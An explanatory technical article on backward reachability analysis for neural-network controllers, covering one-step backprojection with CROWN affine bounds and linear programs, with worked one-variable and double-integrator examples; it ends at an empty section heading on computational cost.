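# One-step backprojection of neural feedback loops with linear and mixed-integer programs

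## The question: which states reach an unsafe set in one step

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. At every time step, the network takes the system's state (for a robot, this might be its position and speed) and computes a control input, which moves the system to its next state. These controllers are fast and can handle complicated nonlinear systems, but the usual ways of training them don't guarantee safety. Simulating the loop from many starting states can reveal failures, but no finite number of simulations can show that there are none.

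Reachability analysis works with whole sets of states at once. Forward reachability starts from the set of possible initial states and computes where the system could go. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes which states lead into it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives an example where the direction matters. A robot approaches an obstacle head-on, and its controller steers above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. A forward method that keeps one convex set per time step has to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle, so it cannot certify this controller, even though it never collides. Backward analysis shows that the controller is safe, because the states that lead into the obstacle do not overlap the starting set.

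One-step backprojection, the basic step in backward analysis, bounds the set of states from which the network drives the system into the unsafe set at the next time step.

### The loop, the target and two sets of predecessors

In the simplest setting the dynamics are linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, with u = π(x).

Here x is the state vector, x⁺ is the state one time step later, u is the control input, and A, B and c are known. The controller π is a feedforward ReLU network, which alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each entry. Starting from h₀ = x, each hidden layer computes hₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ + bₖ), and the output layer applies an affine map without a ReLU. The weights Wₖ and biases bₖ are already trained and stay fixed during the analysis. Every control input must lie in a bounded set U, the control limits, which represent what the actuators can deliver.

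The target set T is a convex set that contains the unsafe region, for instance a box around an obstacle. Two sets of predecessors matter. The backprojection set contains the states that the network itself sends into T:

P = { x : Ax + Bπ(x) + c ∈ T }.

The backreachable set contains the states that some allowed control would send into T, whether or not the network would choose it:

R = { x : Ax + Bu + c ∈ T for some u ∈ U }.

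P is the set of interest. R is useful because its definition does not involve the network and because P ⊆ R. For any x in P, the control u = π(x) lies within the control limits and moves x into T, so x belongs to R.

The containment P ⊆ R can fail if the network's output leaves U. For example, if x⁺ = x + u, T = U = [−1, 1] and π(x) = −x, the controller sends every state to 0, so P is the whole real line, while R is only [−2, 2]. If a network's raw output can exceed the limits, the analysed model therefore needs to include a clipping stage. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) note that clipping to an interval can be written with two ReLUs, and they append it to the network as extra layers.

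The names of these sets vary between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for P, the states that reach the target under the network's own control. Its method does not need control limits, so it does not need a separate name for R. Anyone comparing results across papers should check whether a figure refers to P or R.

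### A worked example with an exact answer

A loop with one state variable is small enough to solve by hand, and it gives a yardstick for approximate methods. It comes from none of the papers. Let

x⁺ = x + u, π(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1, T = [−1, 1], U = [−1, 1].

So A = B = 1, c = 0, and the network has one hidden layer with two neurons. Each neuron is either off (its ReLU outputs 0) or on, and the state decides which:

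| State | ReLU(x+1) | ReLU(x−1) | u = π(x) | x⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | x − 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 0 | x | 2x |
| x ≥ 1 | x + 1 | x − 1 | 1 | x + 1 |

The network outputs x clipped to [−1, 1], so it respects the control limits. The control always has the same sign as the state and therefore pushes the system away from 0. That is reasonable if the unsafe region sits around 0, but a system that starts too close to 0 cannot leave the region in one step.

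How close is too close? For x ≤ −1 the next state is at most −2, outside the target. For x ≥ 1 it is at least 2, also outside. In between, the next state is 2x, which lies in [−1, 1] exactly when x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Hence

P = [−0.5, 0.5].

The backreachable set R is much larger. If |x| ≤ 2, the control −x/2 is within the limits and moves the state to x/2, which lies in the target. If |x| > 2, even the largest allowed control towards 0 leaves the state outside the target. So R = [−2, 2], four times as long as P. The states in R but not in P could enter the target under some other controller, but do not under this one.

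### Over-approximation for obstacles, under-approximation for goals

For a network of realistic size, an analyst usually can't write P down like this and has to decide which kind of error is tolerable. An over-approximation P̄ is guaranteed to contain P but may include extra states. An under-approximation is guaranteed to lie inside P but may miss some states. Avoiding an obstacle requires an over-approximation. In the example, any state outside the over-approximation [−0.8, 0.8] is also outside P, so it can't move into the unsafe set in one step. This holds however loose the bound is, although a loose bound causes false alarms at states such as 0.7, which actually moves to 1.4. The under-approximation [−0.4, 0.4] would miss dangerous states such as 0.45, which moves to 0.9 in the unsafe set. If the target is instead a goal, such as a charging dock, the analyst needs an under-approximation.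 Every state in [−0.4, 0.4] certainly reaches the goal, while the over-approximation wrongly includes 0.7.

When a range of possible outputs replaces the network's exact output, the same distinction becomes a choice between "some" and "every". An over-approximation collects the states from which *some* control in the range leads to the target, and an under-approximation collects those from which *every* control in the range does. Loose ranges enlarge the over-approximation, which raises more false alarms, and shrink the under-approximation, which may even become empty. Everett and colleagues saw this second effect with a double integrator, a model of a point mass with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its control. When they divided the target into a coarse 2 × 2 grid, their under-approximation had clear gaps, because for some cells no state passed the "every control"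 test. Finer grids covered the target much better.

If wind or model error can shift the next state, a single state has many possible successors, and "reaches the target" can mean that it *may reach* the target under some disturbance or that it *must reach* it under all of them. The FABRIC paper treats the two separately. Checking that the system avoids a set requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach it, and checking that it attains a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short paper by the same group from two months earlier, used the "must" definition for both. Read literally, that definition leaves out states that only some disturbances push into the unsafe set. The short paper's optimisation problem lets the disturbance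 take any allowed value, so the bounds it computes do cover such states, and the error seems to be only in the definition. Without disturbances, as in the loop above, each state has exactly one successor and the two notions are the same.

### Why not run the network backwards

For systems without neural networks, switching from forward to backward analysis taklittle more than a change of variables. With a network in the loop, two features of ordinary networks make it hard to trace the set of dangerous controls backward, layer by layer, to the states that produce them.

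The first difficulty is the activation function. ReLU sends every negative input to 0, so from an output of 0 we can tell only that the input was in (−∞, 0]. In the worked example, every state x ≥ 1 gives the control u = 1, so going backwards from that one value gives an unbounded set. Everett and colleagues point out that this makes the sets grow to infinity very quickly.

The weight matrices are the other obstacle, because they need not be square, and even square ones may be singular. The output layer of the example computes u = a − b − 1 from the two hidden values a and b. Every pair on the line a − b = 1.5 gives a control of 0.5, but the hidden layer can produce only one of them, (1.5, 0). More generally, *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) notes that there are infinitely many solutions whenever a network has more inputs than outputs.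 Controllers often do. For example, a quadrotor model that Everett and colleagues study has six state variables and three control inputs.

A feedback loop adds another difficulty because the target constrains Ax + Bu + c, which depends on both the state and the control. The target alone therefore does not determine which controls are unsafe. For example, a control of 1 is safe at x = 1 but would be unsafe at x = −1.

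One can still recover P exactly by going through the neurons' on/off patterns one by one, as in the table above. Two neurons allow four patterns, of which one cannot occur here, but each further neuron can double the count. The preimage method just mentioned takes exponential time for a similar reason and, according to the paper that presents it, is unusable for large networks in practice. Rober and colleagues also treat the exact set as computationally intractable. Another option is to design networks to be invertible, or to train them towards invertibility. This would restrict the analysis to specially built controllers, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to check an already trained controller.

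### Linear programs and boxes

The methods that do scale replace inversion with optimisation. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function over all points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. These points form a convex region with flat sides, and if the optimum is finite, a solver finds the true optimum. If no point satisfies the constraints, the solver reports that too, which in backprojection means that no state leads into the target.

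LPs can bound a set of states by computing the minimum and maximum of each state variable over the set. The two LPs for each variable give an interval, and the intervals together form the smallest axis-aligned hyper-rectangle, or box, that contains the set. For the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 in the plane, four LPs return −1 and 1 for each variable, so the box is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The square has twice the area of the diamond and includes points such as (0.9, 0.9) that are well outside it. This extra area comes from the shape of the box and would remain even if the LPs were solved exactly.

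Loosening a constraint can only enlarge the region, so the minimum cannot rise and the maximum cannot fall. A weaker linear constraint can therefore replace one that cannot be stated exactly, and the resulting box will still contain the true set.

The constraint u = π(x) needs this treatment. The feasible region of an LP contains the midpoint of any two of its points. In the example, (x, u) = (−2, −1) and (1, 1) satisfy u = π(x), but their midpoint (−0.5, 0) does not, because π(−0.5) = −0.5. Linear constraints on x and u therefore cannot describe the network exactly, and an LP has to use affine bounds that enclose it.

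### Where the method comes from

Everett and colleagues introduced the approach in 2021, in a paper mostly about forward reachability. Their method first ignores the network and uses LPs to compute a box around R. It then bounds the controller on that box with CROWN, an existing forward tool, so nothing has to be passed backwards through the network. CROWN gives an affine lower and an affine upper bound on the control as functions of the state. These bounds hold only on a bounded domain, which is why the box is computed first. Finally, the method collects the states from which every control between the two bounds leads into the target. The result is an under-approximation of P, suited to checking goals.

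This last step needs no solver. For each inequality that describes the target, the signs of the entries of B determine the worst control within the bounds, and substituting that control leaves an inequality in the state alone. Rober, Everett and How wanted to certify obstacle avoidance, so in 2022 they kept the first two steps and changed "every control" to "some control". The same control then has to satisfy all the inequalities, and substituting the most favourable control separately for each one would admit states that no single control takes into the target. They therefore left the control as an unknown alongside the state and solved two LPs per state variable over both. The result is a box guaranteed to contain P, and they named the algorithm that repeats this over several time steps BReach-LP. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022)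 later extended the framework to nonlinear dynamics, encoding the network with binary variables instead of the affine bounds.

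## Finding a first bounded domain for the controller's inputs

Affine bounds on a ReLU network hold only over a bounded set of inputs. For a single neuron, a line az + b that lies above max(0, z) for every real z would need a ≥ 1 because of large positive z and a ≤ 0 because of large negative z, so no such line exists. For z between −2 and 3, however, the line 0.6z + 1.2 lies above the ReLU and touches it at both ends. Over the wider interval from −20 to 30, the corresponding line is 0.6z + 12, and its gap to the ReLU at z = 0 is ten times as large. The relaxation domain, the set of inputs over which the bounds hold, should therefore be bounded and as small as possible.

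In forward analysis, the analyst specifies the initial states, which are the controller's first inputs, so the domain is already known. In backward analysis, the relevant inputs are the states in P, which is unknown. The analyst therefore has to choose a domain that contains all of P before knowing anything about P. The bounds hold only inside this domain, so the later linear programs must keep the state within it, and the result omits any part of P that lies outside. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022), which presents a later method, attributes much of the looseness of earlier backprojection methods to the domain they used at this step.

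### What a guess costs

The one-variable loop with x⁺ = x + u, a network that clips x to [−1, 1] and the target [−1, 1] has the exact answer P = [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know this guesses that all dangerous states lie in [−L, L], for some L ≥ 1, and runs CROWN on that interval. CROWN bounds the network neuron by neuron, and here its bounds come to

(L+1)/(2L) · x − (L−1)/2 ≤ π(x) ≤ (L+1)/(2L) · x + (L−1)/2.

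A state can enter the target only if x + u ≤ 1 for some control u between these two lines. The lower line is the most favourable choice, and substituting it gives

x ≤ L(L+1)/(3L+1).

The same limit applies to −x by symmetry. At L = 1 the bound on |x| is 0.5, which is exact. It is 1.88 at L = 5 and 3.55 at L = 10, and for large L it grows like L/3. The backreachable set R, which ignores the network, is [−2, 2], so any guess for L above about 5.4 gives a looser bound than R.

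The bound is loose because the relaxation allows controls that the network never produces. At x = 3.55 and L = 10, the lower line allows u = −2.55, while the network outputs 1 there and never goes below −1. Adding the constraint |u| ≤ 1 to the linear programs would bring the bound back to 2. Better affine bounds would also help, and the best possible lines for this network give 2L/(L+3), or 1.54 at L = 10, but there is no known efficient way to find them for a network of realistic size.

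A guess that is too small or in the wrong place is worse. On the interval [2, 3], the network always outputs 1 and the next state lies between 3 and 4. The linear programs therefore have no solution, which would suggest that no state leads into the target. This is true for the states between 2 and 3, but not for 0.3, which moves to 0.6.

### Dropping the network

Rober and colleagues get around the circularity with the box around R, which depends on the control limits but not on the network. For each state variable xₖ, BReach-LP solves two linear programs:

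minimise and maximise xₖ over all x and u, subject to Ax + Bu + c ∈ T and u ∈ U.

T and U are convex sets with flat sides, so every constraint is linear. The optimal values give R̄, the smallest box containing R. Only the objective changes from one program to the next. A quadrotor model with six state variables and three controls needs twelve programs with nine unknowns each. The number of neurons in the controller doesn't affect the amount of computation, because the controller doesn't appear in these programs.

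The box also contains P, because it contains R by construction and R contains P as long as the network's outputs stay within the control limits.

A lower bound from the solver can safely be slightly too low, but if it is slightly too high, the box can cut off part of P. Solvers work to a numerical tolerance, so a careful implementation widens the box a little. Akinwande and colleagues, who solve harder mixed-integer programs, report certified bounds on the optimum for this reason.

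In the one-variable loop, the two programs return [−2, 2], which is R. The box always equals R when there is a single state variable and the constraints are convex, so here the box adds no over-approximation beyond that from ignoring the network.

The double integrator shows what happens with two state variables. Its position p and velocity v follow

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u, v⁺ = v + u.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, place an obstacle at [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], that is, positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. Let the control limits be [−1, 1]. The second equation gives v = v⁺ − u, which lies between −0.25 − 1 and 0.25 + 1. Substituting this into the first gives p = p⁺ − v⁺ + 0.5u, which lies between 4.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 and 5 + 0.25 + 0.5. So

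R̄ = [3.75, 5.75] × [−1.25, 1.25].

At the largest position, 5.75, the mass is moving back towards the obstacle at speed 1.25. It brakes as hard as it can and arrives at position 5 with velocity −0.25.

This calculation works whenever A is invertible and T and U are boxes, and no solver is needed. The previous state is x = A⁻¹(x⁺ − Bu − c), and the half-widths of R̄ are

|A⁻¹| r_T + |A⁻¹B| r_U,

where r_T and r_U are the half-widths of T and U and the bars take the absolute value of each matrix entry. For the double integrator the target contributes (0.5, 0.25) and the control limits contribute (0.5, 1), which add up to (1, 1.25). Most of the spread in velocity therefore comes from the control limits. Limits of ±2 would give half-widths of (1.5, 2.25).

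R is a slanted hexagon with area 1.75, and the box around it has area 5. Some corners of the box contain states that no allowed control could take into the target. At (5.75, 1.25), for instance, the control must be −1 to bring the velocity down to 0.25, and the mass then ends up at position 6.5. These extra states don't invalidate the guarantee, but CROWN's bounds are looser because they have to cover them.

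### When the box is infinite

If A is invertible and both T and U are bounded, the formula above gives a finite box. Without these conditions, the linear programs can be unbounded.

One cause is a singular matrix A, for which some nonzero direction d satisfies Ad = 0. Moving the state along d has no effect on the next state, so if (x, u) satisfies the constraints, so does (x + td, u) for every number t. The programs that minimize and maximize xₖ are then unbounded whenever dₖ ≠ 0. Singular matrices can arise in ordinary models. Suppose the state includes the previous command w, stored so that the network can read it, and the dynamics are p⁺ = p + u and w⁺ = u. The next state doesn't depend on w, so every value of w is a possible predecessor. A nearly singular matrix gives a finite box that may be too large to help. With x⁺ = 0.01x + u and T = U = [−1, 1], the box is [−200, 200].

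An unbounded target has the same effect. An obstacle target usually limits position but not velocity, because a collision counts at any speed. If the target for the double integrator is the position range [4.5, 5] with every velocity allowed, then a mass at position −95 with velocity 100 reaches it in one step, and faster masses reach it from farther away.

In the conference paper on BReach-LP, these programs include only the target and the control limits. In the longer paper that followed, Rober and colleagues add the constraint x ∈ X, where X is a given convex set of states. They use the same example, in which allowing very high velocities makes the range of positions in the backprojection set very wide, even though the analyst may know that the system never moves that fast. For the double integrator with the position-only target, a speed limit of 2 confines the position to [2, 7.5], while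 a limit of 100 confines it to [−96, 105.5].

Bounding the target also gives a finite box, and the published benchmarks do this, but it changes what counts as reaching the target. The quadrotor obstacle in the longer paper includes only states with every velocity component between −1 and 1, so a step that ends at a position inside the obstacle with a speed of 2 doesn't count as entering the target.

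What entitles an analyst to a particular X? There are a few possible grounds, and they differ in strength:

- A physical limit, such as a top speed that the vehicle can't exceed whatever the control. For nonlinear systems Rober and colleagues build this into the model by clipping the state. They don't clip linear systems, because clipping would make them nonlinear. The linear model can therefore leave X, and X is then an assumption about the real system that the model doesn't enforce.
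- A bound on what the system can reach in the time considered. If the double integrator starts with a speed of at most 0.5 and the control never exceeds 1, its speed after five steps is at most 5.5. This holds for every controller within the limits.
- The region the analyst wants to certify. Akinwande and colleagues define an operating domain in this sense and assume that it contains the states in which they expect the system to remain.

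Including a state region X in the programs weakens the guarantee, because the box is then guaranteed to contain only the part of P that lies in X. Rober and colleagues define R with the condition x ∈ X but define P without it, so their statement that P lies inside R depends on their assumption that X contains all possible previous states. If a gust of wind pushes the system out of X, the analysis no longer covers it.

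If the programs have no solution over the state region X, no allowed control takes any state in X into the target, so the analyst can stop without examining the network.

### When the network exceeds the control limits

The papers assume that the network's output stays inside U. The DRIP paper by Everett and colleagues, for example, defines the controller as a function from X to U, which immediately implies that R contains P. But an ordinary feedforward controller ends in an affine layer, which does not by itself keep the output inside U.

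The training procedure doesn't guarantee it either. Rober and colleagues trained the controller for their ground robot to imitate velocity commands from a formula that clips them to [−1, 1]. They used 100,000 samples from a square region and minimised the mean squared error. This pushes the outputs towards the clipped commands, but an output of 1.05 adds almost nothing to the loss. There were no training data outside the sampled square, and a ReLU network continues linearly far from the origin, so its output may grow without limit. For the quadrotor, the network learned to imitate commands of ±4 in an inner region around the origin and at most ±2 elsewhere. Limits of ±2, based only on the outer region, would be wrong in the inner one.

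A small example shows how bad the result can be. Let

x⁺ = x − clip(x, −1, 1), T = [0.5, 1].

The controller pushes the state towards 0 with a control of magnitude at most 1. States in [−1, 1] go to 0 in one step, which is outside the target. A state x above 1 moves to x − 1, which lies in the target exactly when x is between 1.5 and 2. A state x below −1 moves to x + 1, which is negative and so also outside the target. So P = [1.5, 2].

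Now suppose the analyst wrongly takes the control limits to be ±0.5. The programs then require x + u to lie in [0.5, 1] with |u| ≤ 0.5, and they return the box [0, 1.5], which shares only one point with P. The state 1.8 lies outside this box, so the analysis would report it as safe, even though it moves to 0.8, inside the target. The programs are feasible and have finite optima, so the calculation gives no warning. The later steps can't correct the error because they only search inside the box. With the correct limits of ±1, the box is [−0.5, 2], which contains all of P.

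Setting the limits too wide is a much less serious error. In the first loop, setting them to ±5 instead of ±1 makes the box [−6, 6]. This box still contains P, and CROWN's bounds on it lead to |x| ≤ 2.21 after one pass, which is valid but loose. So when the limits are uncertain, it's better to state them too wide.

Running the network on many states sampled from X is a quick first check. A single output outside U shows that the limits are wrong, but finding none does not prove that they are right.

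### Making the limits true

The most direct remedy is to append the clipping to the network as extra ReLU layers, as in the 2021 paper by Everett and colleagues. The output then lies in U for every state. This is the right model when the actuators saturate. If they don't, and a command of 1.3 produces a control of 1.3, the analysis is sound for the clipped system but not necessarily for the real one.

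The alternative is to prove a range for the raw output and use that range as U. Forward tools such as CROWN do this, but they need a bounded state region X to start from. The range they return can also be very wide. In the first loop, with X = [−10, 10] and the network treated as a black box, CROWN's bounds are 0.55x ± 4.5, so the proven output range is [−10, 10], although the true range is [−1, 1]. Using the proven range as U gives the box [−11, 11], which is sound but larger than X, so the calculation doesn't shrink the domain.

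Akinwande and colleagues object in general to starting from control limits, because tight bounds on a controller are often hard to obtain and loose ones leave the result very conservative. They chose the earlier method's control bounds by parameter search when comparing it with their own. Such a search finds values that perform well, but the guarantee still needs a separate proof that the network's outputs stay within them.

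Their own method needs no control limits. It starts from the operating domain and repeatedly replaces it with the smaller set just computed, an idea they take from DRIP. The published DRIP algorithm still computes its first domain from the control limits, by solving the same two linear programs per state variable, so they are only partly right to credit it with removing the need for bounds on the controller in advance. But DRIP's refinement step works from any set known to contain P, so an analyst without reliable limits could start it from X.

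Kotha and colleagues also begin with a bounded input domain and no control limits. They call the resulting initial bounds on the network's neurons "almost vacuous", and their algorithm uses the target constraint to tighten them. Both approaches remove the danger of wrong control limits, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the state region, and the refinement starts from looser bounds. In the first loop, one pass of CROWN starting from [−10, 10] gives 3.55, whereas the control limits alone give 2.

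## Bounding the controller and solving the linear programs

With the box R̄ in hand, BReach-LP brings the network back in. The full one-step procedure is short:

1. Compute R̄ from the target and the control limits.
2. Run CROWN on R̄ to get an affine lower bound and an affine upper bound on each control input.
3. Solve two LPs per state variable, with the control confined between those bounds. The optimal values are the sides of a box P̄, which contains P.

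The network's weights appear only in the CROWN calculation. The LPs see nothing of the network except the bounds that come out of it.

### Enclosing one neuron between two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to certify classifiers. CROWN bounds a network's outputs over all inputs near a given one, and uses those bounds to compute a guaranteed lower bound on how far the input must move before the classifier's answer changes. Bounding a controller's outputs over a box of states is the same problem.

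CROWN starts with single neurons. Let z be the input to a ReLU neuron, and suppose z stays in [l, r] for every state in the box. (The literature writes [l, u], but u is the control here.) If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if r ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In either case the neuron is called stable, and a single line describes it exactly on the whole box.

If the range crosses 0, the neuron is unstable and needs two lines. The upper line joins the end points of the graph:

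ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l).

Any line sz with a slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. CROWN usually uses slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. The area is (r − l)r/2 for slope 0 and (r − l)(−l)/2 for slope 1, so CROWN uses slope 1 when r ≥ −l, meaning at least half of the interval [l, r] is nonnegative, and slope 0 otherwise.

In the one-variable loop with x⁺ = x + u, T = [−1, 1] and π(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1, the box R̄ is [−2, 2]. Both neurons are unstable there:

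| Neuron | Range of its input | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x+1) | [−1, 3] | 0.75x + 1.5 | x + 1 |
| ReLU(x−1) | [−3, 1] | 0.25x + 0.5 | 0 |

### Carrying the lines back to the state

The output layer adds the first neuron's value and subtracts the second's. An upper bound on the control therefore needs the upper line of the neuron with weight +1 and the *lower* line of the neuron with weight −1:

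π(x) ≤ (0.75x + 1.5) − 0 − 1 = 0.75x + 0.5.

The lower bound makes the opposite choices:

π(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (0.25x + 0.5) − 1 = 0.75x − 0.5.

Deeper networks need the same step once per layer, from the output back to the input. Suppose CROWN already has an upper bound on a control input of the form w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + d, where the h's are the outputs of some hidden layer. It replaces each hᵢ by the neuron's upper line if wᵢ is positive and by its lower line if wᵢ is negative. The result is an affine function of the neurons' inputs, and these are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes them and repeats the step. When it reaches the state, the coefficients form one row of a matrix Ψ and the constant is one entry of a vector α. The lower bound gives Φ and β in the same way, so that for every x in R̄

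Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α.

The lines for a neuron depend on its input range, so CROWN computes the ranges layer by layer, from first to last. In the first hidden layer they follow directly from the box. For a neuron in a later layer, CROWN treats the neuron's input as a network output and carries the lines back to the state, which gives a lower and an upper affine function. It then takes the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one over the box. This requires no solver, because the extreme values of an affine function over a box are its value at the centre plus or minus the sum of the half-widths times the absolute coefficients.

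A second hidden layer can loosen the bounds further, because slack from the first layer widens the input range computed for the second, and a wider range gives a looser upper line. Suppose the controller sends the clipped state through one more ReLU, so that u = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), which is x clipped to [0, 1]. The new neuron's input z lies between 0.75x − 0.5 and 0.75x + 0.5, so CROWN computes its range as [−2, 2], although the true range is [−1, 1]. The upper line for the computed range is 0.5z + 1, and substituting the upper bound on z gives u ≤ 0.375x + 1.25. At x = 2 this allows a control of 2, while the network outputs 1.

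The analysis loses more precision when the controller has several outputs, because CROWN bounds each output separately. The LPs may then set one control to its upper bound and another to its lower bound in the same state, even if both outputs come from the same neurons and always rise and fall together.

### The linear programs

Step 3 uses the following constraints on the state x and the control u:

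- Ax + Bu + c ∈ T, so the next state is in the target;
- Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, so the control is one that the bounds allow;
- x ∈ R̄, so the state is in the region where the bounds hold.

For each state variable xₖ, one LP minimises xₖ over all pairs (x, u) that satisfy these constraints, and another maximises it. The minimum and maximum are the lower and upper bounds of P̄ in that direction.

The equations in the conference paper by Rober and colleagues swap the bounds, defining the upper bound as the minimum and the lower bound as the maximum for both R̄ and P̄. The swap is also in the paper's LaTeX source, and the longer paper repeats it. The conference paper's pseudocode assigns the two correctly, and Akinwande and colleagues, who solve the same kind of pair for a different class of dynamics, also take the minimum as the lower bound. Code that copied the printed equations would produce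 a box whose lower side lies above its upper side. Such a box contains no states, so a check for overlap with the starting states would pass every controller, including unsafe ones.

The size of these LPs doesn't depend on the size of the network. For the quadrotor, with six state variables, three controls and boxes for T and R̄, each LP has nine unknowns and thirty inequalities. The network affects the LP only through the 42 entries of Φ, Ψ, β and α.

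The constraint set leaves out the control limits, and the affine bounds do not enforce them, although the longer paper says the closed-loop model already includes them. In the one-variable loop, the upper bound at x = 2 allows a control of 2, twice the limit. Including u ∈ U adds two inequalities per control. It can only tighten the box, and it is safe whenever the limits are right.

In the one-variable loop the constraints are −1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1, 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.75x + 0.5 and −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. To find the largest x, combine x + u ≤ 1 with u ≥ 0.75x − 0.5. This gives 1.75x ≤ 1.5, so

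x ≤ 6/7 ≈ 0.857.

The LP attains this value with the control u = 1/7, which brings the next state to exactly 1. By symmetry, P̄ = [−0.857, 0.857]. The exact set is P = [−0.5, 0.5], and the starting box is [−2, 2]. At x = 0.857 the real network outputs 0.857 and moves the system to 1.71, so the inclusion of this state in P̄ is a false alarm.

The slopes of the lower lines strongly affect how tight the result is. Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN generalises, gives a neuron's lower line the same slope as its upper line. In this loop that leads to the bounds 0.5x ± 0.75 and then to |x| ≤ 7/6 ≈ 1.17. Choosing slope 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, the reverse of the area rule, gives −0.25x ± 1.5, and the LPs then return all of [−2, 2]. All three results are sound, but the last is no tighter than the one obtained by ignoring the network. On the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested,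 the freedom to choose slopes improved the certified bounds by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

### Why P̄ contains P

The proof takes a dangerous state and shows that no LP can exclude it. Assume, as before, that the network's output always lies in U. Let x be any state in P, and let u = π(x) be the network's control at x.

- By the definition of P, the next state Ax + Bu + c is in T.
- Since u is in U, the state x is in R, and therefore in R̄.
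- Since x is in R̄, CROWN's bounds hold at x, so Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α.

The pair (x, u) therefore satisfies every constraint in step 3, so xₖ lies between the minimum and maximum of the kth state variable over all such pairs. This holds for every k, so x lies in P̄.

The proof only requires the affine bounds to be valid on R̄, not tight, so any other tool that produces valid affine bounds could replace CROWN. The proof also shows that P is empty whenever the LPs have no solution, so an implementation has to return the empty set in that case instead of treating it as a solver error.

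The proofs in both papers by Rober and colleagues use an intermediate set, the states from which some control between the affine bounds reaches the target. As printed, the definition of this set omits the condition x ∈ R̄, so the claim that P̄ contains the set can be false. With the bounds −0.25x ± 1.5 above, for example, the intermediate set is [−3.33, 3.33], while the LPs return [−2, 2]. The result still holds because the LPs include the constraint x ∈ R̄, and adding the condition to the definition repairs the proofs. *BReach-LP* (Rober, 2023), an MIT thesis, presents four variants of the method, each with a proof of soundness.

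### Two sources of slack

Rober and colleagues give two reasons in the longer paper why P̄ can be larger than P. The LPs relax the controller, allowing any control between the affine bounds and not only the network's own. P̄ is also an axis-aligned box, even if the states that satisfy the constraints form some other shape.

In the one-variable loop, all the slack comes from the relaxation. P is an interval, so the smallest box around it is P itself, and with an exact description of the network the two LPs would return ±0.5. Most of the slack is unavoidable with one pair of straight lines on [−2, 2], because even the best such pair gives 0.8. CROWN's neuron-by-neuron construction raises this to 0.857. The result was exact on [−1, 1] because both neurons are stable there and the two bounds coincide. Splitting the domain into cells relies on the same effect.

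The double integrator can show the opposite case. The obstacle is [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], the control limits are again ±1, and the controller brakes by negating the output of the clipping network, so u = −clip(v, −1, 1). For every velocity between −1.25 and 1.25, the positions from which the mass ends up in the obstacle form an interval of length 0.5, which shifts to smaller positions as the velocity rises. P is therefore a slanted band with an area of 1.25.

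On R̄ = [3.75, 5.75] × [−1.25, 1.25], CROWN bounds the control by −0.9v ± 0.125. The states from which some control between these bounds reaches the obstacle form a slightly wider band, with an area of about 1.56. But the smallest box around either band is R̄, with an area of 5, so the final LPs return the same box as the calculation that ignored the network, and a tighter relaxation wouldn't help. One false alarm is the state (5.5, 1), in which the mass has already passed the obstacle and is moving away, and the controller stops it at position 6.

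LPs can optimise any linear function of the state, not just single variables. In this loop, minimising and maximising p + 0.55v takes two more programs and gives 4.4375 ≤ p + 0.55v ≤ 5.0625. Together with the velocity limits, these two inequalities describe the wider band exactly and reduce the area from 5 to 1.56. The useful direction is easy to find here from the controller's bounds, but in six dimensions it is less obvious which directions to add. Rober and colleagues leave other set shapes to future work.

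The usual error measure does not count this kind of slack. Rober and colleagues subtract the area of the tightest box around P from the area of the computed box, then divide by the area of the tightest box. The error is 0.71 for the one-variable loop and 0 for the braking controller, although the braking controller's P̄ has four times the area of P. A low error shows that the relaxation makes the box only slightly larger than the tightest one, but estimating how many false alarms to expect requires comparing P̄ with P itself.

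### Other activation functions

For linear dynamics, the method works with any activation function that CROWN can bound between two lines. Zhang and colleagues derive these lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

The lines for tanh depend on the input range, because the curve bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole range is negative, the upper line joins the two end points. If it is all positive, the upper line is a tangent. If the range crosses 0, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve to the right of 0, or joins the two end points if the touching point would fall outside the range. The lower lines are the mirror image.

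The linear bounds on a ReLU neuron are exact on any domain where the neuron is stable. Tanh is curved everywhere, so its two bounding lines never coincide, but they are close together when the input range is short. Tanh has an advantage over ReLU in choosing control limits. If the last hidden layer uses tanh, each of its outputs lies between −1 and 1 for every state, so the magnitude of control j can never exceed |bⱼ| plus the sum of the absolute weights in row j of the output layer. This gives a proven U without any assumption about the states, though U is often wide.

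CROWN can also bound a neuron by quadratic functions, but BReach-LP does not use them because a quadratic bound on the control would make the programs nonlinear. The extension to nonlinear dynamics works only with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, leaky ReLU and hard tanh.

### What the computation costs

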